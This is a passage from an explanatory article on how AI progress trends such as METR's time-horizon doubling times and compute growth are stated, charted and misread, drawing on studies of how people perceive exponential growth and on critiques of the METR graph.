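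These cases are few, and they are not a fair sample, because people write about trends that lasted and forget those that ended after a year. The rule also doesn't determine which line to extend. In January 2026 a forecaster who trusted trends could have chosen a doubling time of 207, 131 or 89 days, and the horizons these imply for the end of the year differ by a factor of six. A trend fitted over a long window has lasted through more changes of cause, while one fitted over a short window gives more weight to current causes. The choice between them moves the forecast date for month-long tasks by more than a year.

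## How doubling times are reported and what readers take from them

Publishers can state one slope in several forms, and people understand some of them much better than others. METR's estimate for models released since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, is equivalent to each of these:

| Form | The same slope |
|---|---|
| Doubling time | 131 days, or 4.3 months |
| Growth factor | 6.9× a year |
| Percentage | 590% a year, or 17% a month |
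| Logarithmic chart | A straight line that climbs 2.8 doublings a year |
| Linear chart | A curve that gains half its final height in the last 131 days |

The percentage looks far more dramatic than the factor, although both describe the same growth. A linear chart has a similar effect. If it covers three years, the curve stays in the bottom seventh of the chart for the first two, then seems to shoot up at the end. Any other three years of the same trend would look the same, because the top of the axis rises with the latest value. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to epidemic growth, gives the example of drops of water that double in number every ten seconds. They fill an Olympic swimming pool in six minutes, but after five minutes the pool is only about 1.5 per cent full.

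The word "exponential" alone gives no pace. Savings at 2 per cent interest also grow exponentially, and they take 35 years to double.

### Experiments on exponential growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge exponential growth. Their experiments mostly concern pollution, disease or money, so applying the results to AI charts is an inference.

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people the start of a pollution index that grew about 2.7-fold a year and asked for its value in the tenth year. Nine out of ten answered with less than half the correct figure. People did expect the growth to compound, but at far too low a rate. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, their answers fitted a growth factor of

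α × e^(βb)

where e^b is the true factor, α is 1 or slightly more, and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone who sees a quantity double every seven months continues it as though it doubled every 35.

In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people extrapolated falling exponential series considerably better than rising ones. An AI equivalent would be the size of the smallest model that can pass a given test, reported as a halving time.

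People also misjudge growth that has already happened. In one study from *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7 per cent.

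### Doubling times against growth rates

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether the wording of a growth rate makes a difference. They recruited 459 students at Swiss universities, excluding those in science and mathematics, and described a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Some students read that cases grew by 26 per cent a day, while others read that they doubled every three days, which is practically the same rate.

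About half of the students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and the rest estimated the time until a million cases. Each student also answered for slower growth (9 per cent a day, or a doubling every eight days) and estimated the benefit of slowing the disease from the faster rate to the slower one. Schonger and Sele asked the students not to use calculators and paid everyone the same fee. The table gives the median answers, with the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit in parentheses.

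| Question | Correct answer | Students given growth rates | Students given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing the disease | 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
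| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained by slowing the disease | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

On all six questions, a smaller share of students underestimated when given a doubling time instead of a growth rate, although the differences in share on the two questions about slowing the disease could be due to chance. In the first row, the median answer amounts to about four doublings with growth rates and eight with doubling times, and the correct number is ten. A likely reason is that dividing 30 days by three gives ten doublings, while few people can compound 26 per cent thirty times in their heads. The doubling times of AI trends seldom divide so neatly, so the advantage may be smaller there.

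Asking for a time instead of a number of cases helped even more. For an AI trend, this would mean stating when the time horizon would reach a working week instead of how long it would be in three years. Readers seem to understand this form best, but such a date is a projection that goes beyond what the fit supports.

Students found changes of pace especially hard to judge. Among those who estimated the avoided cases first, 66 per cent of those given growth rates and 76 per cent of those given doubling times gave a number smaller than the gap between their own two case estimates. Readers of AI news face a similar problem when a published estimate changes. METR's revision from 165 days to 131 shortens the doubling time by only a fifth, but it raises the implied growth over three years from 100-fold to about 330-fold.

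Warning readers about the bias may not help much. Among the students who estimated case numbers, 83 per cent of those given growth rates and 91 per cent of those given doubling times thought that most other participants would guess too low, yet most of them guessed too low themselves on the fast-growth question. They were also well educated. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in a second analysis of the data, *Intuition and exponential growth*, that the most common subjects were law, medicine and architecture.

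### Logarithmic against linear charts

In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of the country's total COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. Roughly half saw a linear axis and the rest saw a logarithmic one. The researchers asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. Their summary for general readers, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), reports that 84 per cent of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41 per cent of the logarithmic group.

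The gap was wider on a similar question about an invented disease. The published regression implies that 92 per cent of the linear group and 10 per cent of the logarithmic group answered correctly. Such a low share suggests that people in the logarithmic group made the same mistake rather than guessed, perhaps because they took the flattening of the curve for a fall in new deaths.

Both groups also predicted total deaths one week ahead. The average prediction was 63,429 with the linear chart and 71,250 with the logarithmic one. The actual number was 54,256. The two groups were equally confident in their answers.

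These questions may have favoured the linear chart. A reader of the summary objected that they all tested how well people could judge a rate of change over a single week, which is easy to see on a linear chart. The reader suspected that a logarithmic chart would work better for seeing whether growth had slowed, or for predicting four weeks ahead. The researchers replied that they could not rule this out.

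Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, tested a longer prediction. They recruited 122 volunteers through social media and explained logarithmic scales to them. Each volunteer saw 20 charts of the first 20 days of an invented outbreak and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Estimates from logarithmic charts were close to correct when growth averaged 31 per cent a day, and were more accurate than estimates from linear charts at 31 and 34 per cent. At higher rates the logarithmic charts had less of an advantage. The largest underestimates came from linear charts whose vertical axis extended far above the data.

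The advantage of a logarithmic chart is probably that exponential growth appears on it as a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that participants extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias.

It is less clear whether the choice of axis changes opinions. Romano and colleagues report that it affected support for closing businesses and for a tax to pay for masks. But the two groups' raw policy answers hardly differed. The differences were significant only after the researchers adjusted for other variables, including answers to the comprehension questions, which the choice of chart had also affected. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* reports no effect on support for confinement in a survey of 2,500 Canadians.

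If these results carry over to AI, a logarithmic chart is better for judging whether a trend has held steady, and a linear chart is better for comparing the increases over two periods, so it would help to publish both. Charts of time horizons might be harder to read than charts of deaths because they have time on both axes.

### How publishers word their trends

METR publishes answers to common questions about time horizons alongside its chart. It explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI agent can work alone for two hours, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do a professional's full day of work, partly because METR timed people who were new to the project. METR also warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, for example, it had no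 horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the original study's main authors, says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. It also puts the growth in time horizons at about sixfold in nine months, a doubling time of 3.5 months if growth was steady. Because this figure is calculated from measurements at two dates rather than from a fitted line, an error in either measurement affects it directly.

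Epoch AI usually reports growth as a yearly factor. It estimates that frontier training compute grew 4.2× a year after 2018, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.6× to 4.9×, equivalent to doubling times of 5.2 to 6.5 months. It also gives an 80 per cent interval for the date when growth slowed, from October 2016 to August 2019. METR reports 95 per cent intervals, which are wider for the same data. At that level, Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate would run from about 3.5× to 5×.

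Different wording can make a single release sound like several pieces of news. METR published revised estimates in January 2026 and said the trend looked "a little different". *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum post, reported a similar overall trend since 2021 but a shorter doubling time since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, whose title also included "Now 10x/Year", compared that rate with about 3× a year before 2024. The Indian Express later wrote that the length of tasks had been doubling roughly every seven months and was now doubling every three to four months.

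These accounts are all broadly compatible with METR's estimates because they emphasise different periods. But the newspaper gave no dates or intervals for its two rates. It also said an AI agent could complete the tasks "reliably", whereas METR's main measure requires success only half the time.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a doubling "roughly every four months". Any doubling time from 3.5 to 4.5 months rounds to four, so annual growth could be anywhere from 6.3× to 10.8×. Over three years, the range is 256× to about 1,250×.

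### OpenAI's comparison with Moore's law

Readers also judge a doubling time by what the publisher compares it with. In 2018 OpenAI compared its trend in training compute with Moore's law, which it said had a doubling time of 18 months. At that rate, growth would have been only 12-fold over the period in which AI compute grew more than 300,000-fold. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes the original wording. OpenAI later changed the 18 months to two years and the 12-fold growth to 7-fold.

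PC Gamer's *OpenAI boss suggests there's the equivalent of Moore's law for AI* recounts that Moore also changed his estimate, from the yearly doubling he observed in 1965 to a doubling every two years in 1975. At OpenAI's 3.4 months per doubling, growth of 300,000-fold takes 62 months. The table compares this with growth under each version of Moore's law over the same period.

| Doubling time for Moore's law | Growth in 62 months | AI compute growth divided by this |
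|---|---|---|
| 12 months (Moore, 1965) | 36× | 8,400 |
| 18 months (OpenAI, original) | 11× | 28,000 |
| 24 months (Moore, 1975; OpenAI, corrected) | 6× | 50,000 |

OpenAI's figures of 12× and 7× are slightly higher, possibly because it used a somewhat longer period. The correction left the growth of AI compute at 300,000-fold but nearly doubled the ratio of that growth to the growth under Moore's law.

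The comparison also mixes two kinds of growth. Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a single chip, whereas OpenAI attributed its trend mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Much of the gap therefore comes from bigger projects rather than faster chips.

### What a complete statement contains

"AI is doubling every four months" is a typical bare headline. It doesn't tell readers what is doubling, or since when. A complete statement has six parts, which METR's January 2026 figures can supply:

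| Part | METR's January 2026 estimate |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Length of software tasks in skilled-human time, at 50% success |
| Systems | Frontier models that METR tested |
| Window | Releases from 2023 to November 2025 |
| Interval | 107 to 161 days, at 95% confidence |
| Curve | Steady exponential growth |
| Current level | 5 hours 20 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5 |

*On COVID-19 Modelling* recommends that media reporting a doubling time for an outbreak always point out that it makes sense only during exponential growth. Readers also need to know the current level, because a time horizon of two seconds and one of two weeks can have the same doubling time.

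With all six parts, the headline becomes:

A model's time horizon is the length of software task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled human needs. Among the frontier models that METR tested, this horizon doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to November 2025, assuming steady exponential growth (95 per cent interval: 107 to 161 days). The longest horizon in METR's January 2026 estimates was 5 hours 20 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

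The full statement is too long for a headline. If only two parts fit, the best choices are the quantity being measured and the period it covers. Without the quantity, readers can't tell what is growing, and a different starting year can move METR's doubling time outside its confidence interval. A short version could read, "The length of software tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled about every four months since 2023."

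## How doubling times are misread in public debate

Most misreadings of an AI trend omit or change one part of the full claim, such as the quantity measured or the years covered. METR's time-horizon chart is especially prone to this because so many people use it. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and suggests it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that it is holding up the global stock market. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) remarked that a metric loses precision as it becomes a meme. Enthusiasts and sceptics both misread the chart, usually in different ways.

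### Horizons read as working time

An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes METR's trend as a doubling every 5 to 7 months in the length of task an AI can "reliably perform". The word "reliably" is wrong because a model fails half the time at its 50 per cent horizon. Other readers wrongly take a horizon of X hours to mean that the AI works for X hours. *Time horizon limitations*, a January 2026 METR note by one of its researchers, explains that the hours refer to human working time.

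Someone who knows the definition may still conclude that every task shorter than the horizon is ready to hand over. Whether that pays depends largely on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes a person t minutes, the model succeeds with probability p, checking its work takes c minutes, and the person redoes whatever fails. The person then spends on average

c + (1 − p) × t

minutes per task, which is less than t only if c is less than p × t. For a two-hour task at 50 per cent, the check has to take less than an hour. A 20-minute check saves 40 minutes on average, and a 70-minute check makes delegation slower than doing the work by hand. The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure. Where mistakes are costly or hard to spot, the note says, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more.

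METR's data can't show how long a task models can complete with 98 or 99 per cent reliability. The success curve for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a slope of 0.40, reaches 98 per cent at a task length of about 20 seconds, but the curve is least trustworthy on very easy tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them faulty. If 2 per cent of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model's measured 99 per cent horizon would be zero.

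A related mistake is to assume that a doubled horizon doubles the share of work AI can automate. According to the note, a better model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are probably more complicated and take longer to fix. Suppose a person has to step in 20 times during a project, for 15 minutes each time, which takes five hours in total. With a model that has twice the horizon, the person steps in 10 times. If each problem now takes 25 minutes, the total is four hours and ten minutes, so human time falls by only a sixth.

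Converting a horizon into a research speed-up requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and coding by hand on tasks of a given length. METR suggests that screen recordings or logs from coding tools could provide this data. People's own impressions are a poor substitute. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, while METR estimated in the same investigation that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

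### A software trend read as a date for general AI

The commentator Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who lists METR's horizons among several exponential metrics and writes that extrapolating them "suggests very short timelines", meaning forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive soon. A version of this inference spread as soon as METR published its first study. Second Thoughts' 2025 analysis, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, reports that many people took the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers, or at least most remote workers, would arrive within five years.

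METR projected that, if its results carried over to real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Readers kept the time frame and the task length but dropped "if", "many" and "software". Dropping "software" matters most. Most jobs rarely require planning more than a month ahead, so an AI that could do any month of remote work, not only programming, could take over much of the economy.

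Second Thoughts argues that the study is better evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The data available at the time supported this. Going from a 50-minute horizon to 167 working hours takes 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years at seven months each. Anyone who expected AGI by 2027 therefore had to expect horizons to start growing faster than the trend. Horizons have since doubled faster than every seven months, so the argument is now somewhat weaker.

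AI abilities outside software can differ from software abilities in both level and growth rate. METR applied the same method to other kinds of work and found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If visual computer use improved as fast as software work, at 131 days per doubling, it would lag by about two years. If it improved more slowly, the lag would keep growing.

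Different AI skills need not improve at the same rate. Second Thoughts compares them with manufactured goods, which become cheaper as production expands, but not all at the same pace. Wind turbines, for example, have fallen in price more slowly than solar panels. A time horizon may not make sense for some sets of tasks. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, a job's price was unrelated to the models' success rate. Price should be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours, and the METR author says they do not know why the usual link between task length and success was missing.

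METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary software work. On its 16-point scale of messiness, the longer tasks in the original study averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the suite, but that finding covers only the lower half of the scale.

#### How the caveats were lost

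In the 2025 essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis blame METR's publicity for some of the confusion. They praise the technical paper for describing its scope responsibly, but argue that METR's blog and tweets dropped the qualifications and that other people's posts went further. They quote one prediction that within 12 months AI would "do a reasonable job on most >1hr messiest cognitive tasks". None of the tweets they saw considered that a graph about software might not apply to the rest of cognition.

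Their charge is too harsh on the blog post, in which Kwa and colleagues wrote that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that "it is unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact". The charge fits the quoted prediction much better, because the prediction replaces software tasks with nearly all cognitive tasks, and measured, tidy tasks with the messiest ones. Someone who read only the prediction could not tell what METR had tested.

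### Compute growth read as growth in ability or electricity use

Doubling a model's training compute achieves much less than what most people would call a doubling of ability, even in an analysis that treats compute as the main cause of progress, but a fast doubling time for compute can be mistaken for a doubling time for intelligence. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that doubling training compute without improving the algorithms lengthens a model's time horizon by 37 per cent. With a success curve as shallow as that of Claude Opus 4.5, this raises the chance of success on a task at the old horizon from 50 per cent to about 55.

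Investors make the same connection in reverse when they treat rising horizons as proof that more spending will keep them rising. The Indian Express reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the chart will keep climbing. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a May 2026 post, Marcus objects that the chart doesn't show how the improvements came about. He attributes much of the recent progress to tools around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers. His breakdown is a judgement, not a measurement, but his objection holds because a line fitted to horizons and dates contains no information about spending.

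Old growth rates also circulate as if they were current. The claim that AI's computing needs double every 100 days closely matches OpenAI's 2018 figure of 3.4 months, which is 103 days. The match suggests that the claim descends from that figure, though it doesn't prove it. The data behind the 2018 figure end in 2017, and recent fits to the largest training runs give five to six months. The difference is large:

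| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12.6× | 2,000× |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 120× |

Someone who used the old rate as a current one would overestimate compute in three years' time by a factor of about 16.

It is also a mistake to read either rate as growth in electricity use, because chips do more arithmetic per unit of energy over time. Energy use therefore grows more slowly than compute, just as spending does when prices fall. If compute doubles every 5.2 months and, as an illustration, the energy needed for one operation halves every 24 months, energy use doubles every 6.6 months, or grows 3.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold. The power a training run draws can grow more slowly still if developers let it run for longer, since the same energy spread over twice the time needs half the power. All these figures describe the largest training runs.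 They leave out smaller projects and the electricity data centres use to answer customers' requests, so they can't be taken as figures for AI's total electricity use.

### One new model read as a new trend

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Marcus describes a wave of panic on Twitter. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?*, an episode of the writer Cal Newport's podcast, also discussed what its episode guide calls "hysterical tweets".

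A horizon of 16 hours was high but within the range predicted from earlier models. The line fitted to the six METR models in the opening worked example reaches 8.6 hours on 1 April 2026, with a 95 per cent prediction interval of 3.9 to 19 hours. Adding a seventh model with a 16-hour horizon on that date shortens the doubling time from 152.5 days to 143. METR's tasks couldn't measure much beyond 16 hours, so the true horizon might have been higher, but even 64 hours would have shortened the doubling time only to 126 days. The alarming slope comes from comparing the new point with the one just before it.

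Two neighbouring points can just as easily suggest a slowdown. In August 2025, a LessWrong thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), reported that METR had measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. This implies one doubling every 197 days, close to METR's original long-run trend. Less than four months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies one doubling every 101 days. The pace between neighbouring models had apparently doubled, although all three results are compatible with a single steady trend and ordinary scatter.

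One commenter in the thread considered GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress whose accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. This was a more reasonable use of a single result, because it tested a specific forecast, which was off by a factor of almost ten. But the result could not rule out some acceleration. Greenblatt (2025) made this distinction in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. GPT-5 ruled out a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, which he had considered possible, but he also put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. By this measure, progress was around 50 per cent faster than in the past.

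Another safeguard is to compare the new model on a different measure. Marcus points to a chart by the writer Ramez Naam on which Mythos Preview is not far off the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index. He also notes that METR's 80 per cent horizons are much lower than its 50 per cent ones, so the tasks still leave room to measure progress at the 80 per cent level. Later results don't settle whether Mythos Preview was a jump, but they show no sign of a sharp slowdown or acceleration in the overall trend. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is only slightly shorter than METR's January figure of 131 days.

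#### The trillion-pound baby

Marcus calls the opposite mistake, extending a line indefinitely, the "trillion pound baby" fallacy. A baby may double its weight in its first four months. If it weighed seven and a half pounds at birth and kept doubling at that rate, it would pass a trillion pounds at the age of twelve. He applies the comparison to a forecast that Anthropic's annual revenue will reach $2 trillion by 2030, and to a Twitter joke that time horizons will reach 580 times the age of the universe. Reaching that length from 16 hours would take 52 more doublings, or almost 19 years at 131 days each.

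The comparison works against such distant extrapolations but is little help in judging the next few doublings. Doctors know when babies stop growing because they have seen millions of them, while nobody has seen where AI horizons level off. METR's series had also doubled about 11 times by its first paper, whereas a baby's fast growth ends after one or two doublings. Forecasts of three and 52 more doublings extend the same fitted line but need very different support.

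### Wide intervals and a flawed metric read as no growth

In the limitations note, the METR author can't say whether Claude Opus 4.5 really has a horizon of 3.5 hours or 6.5. Measured from GPT-2's 2 seconds in February 2019, a 3.5-hour horizon implies an average doubling time of 6.4 months, and a 6.5-hour horizon implies 6.0 months. The horizons differ by almost a factor of two, but the doubling times differ by only 7 per cent. A sceptic would therefore be wrong to read the note as an admission that METR can't tell whether models are improving.

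Wide intervals limit comparisons between neighbouring models, and according to the note, there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent better than the last. Comparisons across years are still sound. The lower bound for Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes, which is still 20 times GPT-4's horizon on the same tasks. Comparisons between models are also somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Lee was right to distinguish acceleration from growth when he wrote that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact, because one can doubt the acceleration and still be nearly certain about the growth.

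Marcus and Davis object to the graph's vertical axis, which measures tasks by how long they take people. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends mostly on the passage's length, and Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon while Leonard Cohen spent years on "Hallelujah". Marcus and Davis suspect that one could assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, with GPT-4 scoring 50 per cent on both. They conclude that nobody can meaningfully use the graph for prediction.

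Their example shows that a horizon's level depends on the tasks, by a factor of 40 in this case, but it doesn't establish their conclusion. If the choice of tasks multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would be unchanged. The choice would shorten it only if it increasingly favoured newer models, which is possible but needs separate evidence. Their claim that the graph can't be used to predict which particular task AI will master next is better supported.

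#### Witkin's critique

The most sweeping criticism is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer. Witkin argues that METR's benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, and he struggles to name anything substantial that it does show. His main complaints are that the tasks are unrealistic, that models may have seen the solutions, and that the human testers were few, unrepresentative and paid in a way that did not suit the purpose.

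Witkin notes that no model in the original study scored above 30 per cent on the messier half of the tasks, and he would make that the headline. This would have been a useful correction to claims about real work in early 2025. But the figure measures performance at one date, and the same comparison showed models improving at similar rates on both halves. The headline also wouldn't fully address his concern about realism, since even the messier half contained nothing as messy as a research paper.

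Witkin's point about leaked solutions is harder to dismiss. Most of the longer tasks come from the HCAST collection, and METR acknowledges that about 34 per cent of it has public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the study. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. If newer models had learned more of these solutions than older ones, the trend would be too steep. METR later recalculated the results without its published tasks, and most models' 50 per cent horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 per cent, which makes a large effect less likely. But it's unclear whether the recalculation excluded every task with a solution online.

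METR timed people recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin counts 286 successful attempts on the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalise from them to all software engineers. Three attempts give only a rough length for any one task. If individual times typically vary by a factor of 2.2, the average of three is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. These errors partly cancel across many tasks. A bias shared by the whole network, such as being faster than most engineers, remains, but it moves all the horizons together.

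Witkin also finds it bizarre to pay people by the hour while timing them, since slower work earns more. But METR also paid bonuses that gave testers a reason to work quickly. Everyone who succeeded at a task received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time testers took on it. A second bonus, calculated the same way but at the full rate, went to the fastest. On a task that takes two hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would gain $100 by wasting an hour, but would risk losing the $200 speed bonus and would delay the next task, which has its own success bonus. The bonuses offset some of the incentive to work slowly, though they don't guarantee honest times.

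METR replies to such criticism that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would hardly change the doubling time. It also concedes that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, which could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

Better estimates of how long the tasks take humans would therefore change the levels and perhaps the recent acceleration. They could not remove the growth, because models' average score on METR's original tasks rose from 36 per cent for GPT-4 to 75 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, and that rise doesn't depend on human times. Witkin is right that the benchmark can't show whether AI will replace knowledge workers, but that doesn't mean it shows almost nothing.

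### Benchmark horizons and real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, avoids this problem by using data from real work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well the AI agents used by their own research staff perform. Naam compares these with benchmark-based horizons, which he calculates by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons. All his horizons are for 80 per cent success.

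| Benchmark-based estimate | Multiple of OpenAI's real-work horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Same models as in the real work | 33× | 41× |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111× | 114× |
| Frontier on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133× | 177× |

The last row implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. It also compares them with the best models from any company, which accounts for a factor of about four. The first row is the fairer test of whether benchmarks exaggerate what a given model can do.

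#### The gap in level

A 33-fold gap between benchmark and real-work horizons is about five doublings. If both grew at the benchmark rate of one doubling every 131 days, real-work horizons would reach any given length about 22 months after benchmark horizons did. That is a serious correction for anyone who reads METR's chart as a description of office work, which METR has long warned against. Hanania uses a chart of Naam's to dispute the claim that the trends imply very short timelines. The gap only partly supports him, because at equal growth rates it delays each milestone by a fixed time.

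Naam lists three objections to his own comparison, one of which is that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure. This objection has some merit, because the benchmark figures in his ratios are conversions rather than METR measurements. METR's own figures for the newest models would be little better, since its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of at least 24. Even if the conversion were off by a factor of two or three, a large gap would remain.

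Another objection is that Anthropic might be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google understate what AI can do. METR found that Anthropic's models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before, which makes such a lead at the frontier plausible. But that lead can't explain the 33-fold ratio, which compares OpenAI's models on benchmarks with OpenAI's models at work. We would need comparable data from Anthropic to see whether its models have a smaller gap, and Naam criticises the company for not publishing them.

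The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two rates gives an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes, near Naam's 12 minutes. If a fifth of all the tasks were impossible, the horizon on the rest would be 44 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 12-fold.

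Differences in how people estimate task lengths could matter more. METR's contractors came to each task without background knowledge, and they once took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the project, a task OpenAI counts as one hour could count as 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale. That alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The kind of work also matters, since OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 per cent of those to write code for running models.

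#### The gap in growth rate

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts and extrapolations implied. This would be the more important finding, because real-work horizons would then reach each later milestone after a longer delay. If benchmark horizons double every four months and real-work horizons every twelve, a 33-fold gap becomes 132-fold within a year.

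OpenAI's published success rates don't clearly support such slow growth. From March to October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on the two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent on the four-to-eight-hour ones. The table shows logistic curves fitted to these four rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. One fit uses a separate slope for each month, and the other uses a shared slope, which predicted best in METR's own tests.

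| Curve and success level | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes, 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months |
| Separate slopes, 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Shared slope, 50% | 37 minutes | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| Shared slope, 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The same four success rates give a doubling time of either 3.5 or 19 months. The 19-month figure appears only for the 80 per cent horizon with separate slopes. In that case the curve has to extend to tasks far shorter than any in the data. Large gains on the longest tasks flatten the curve, which keeps the 80 per cent horizon short. Results on shorter tasks would help to decide between the rows. This calculation doesn't refute Naam, who covers a different period, but it shows how much a growth rate at 80 per cent can depend on the fit.

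The mix of tasks also changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The success rates overstate the true growth if researchers learned to delegate what agents do well, and understate it if they began delegating harder work. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are less realistic.

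OpenAI's internal benchmarks show no slowdown. Progress on its internal version of the Epoch index has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. These figures don't show whether models are improving at the same pace on work without a clear right answer. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Two ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.
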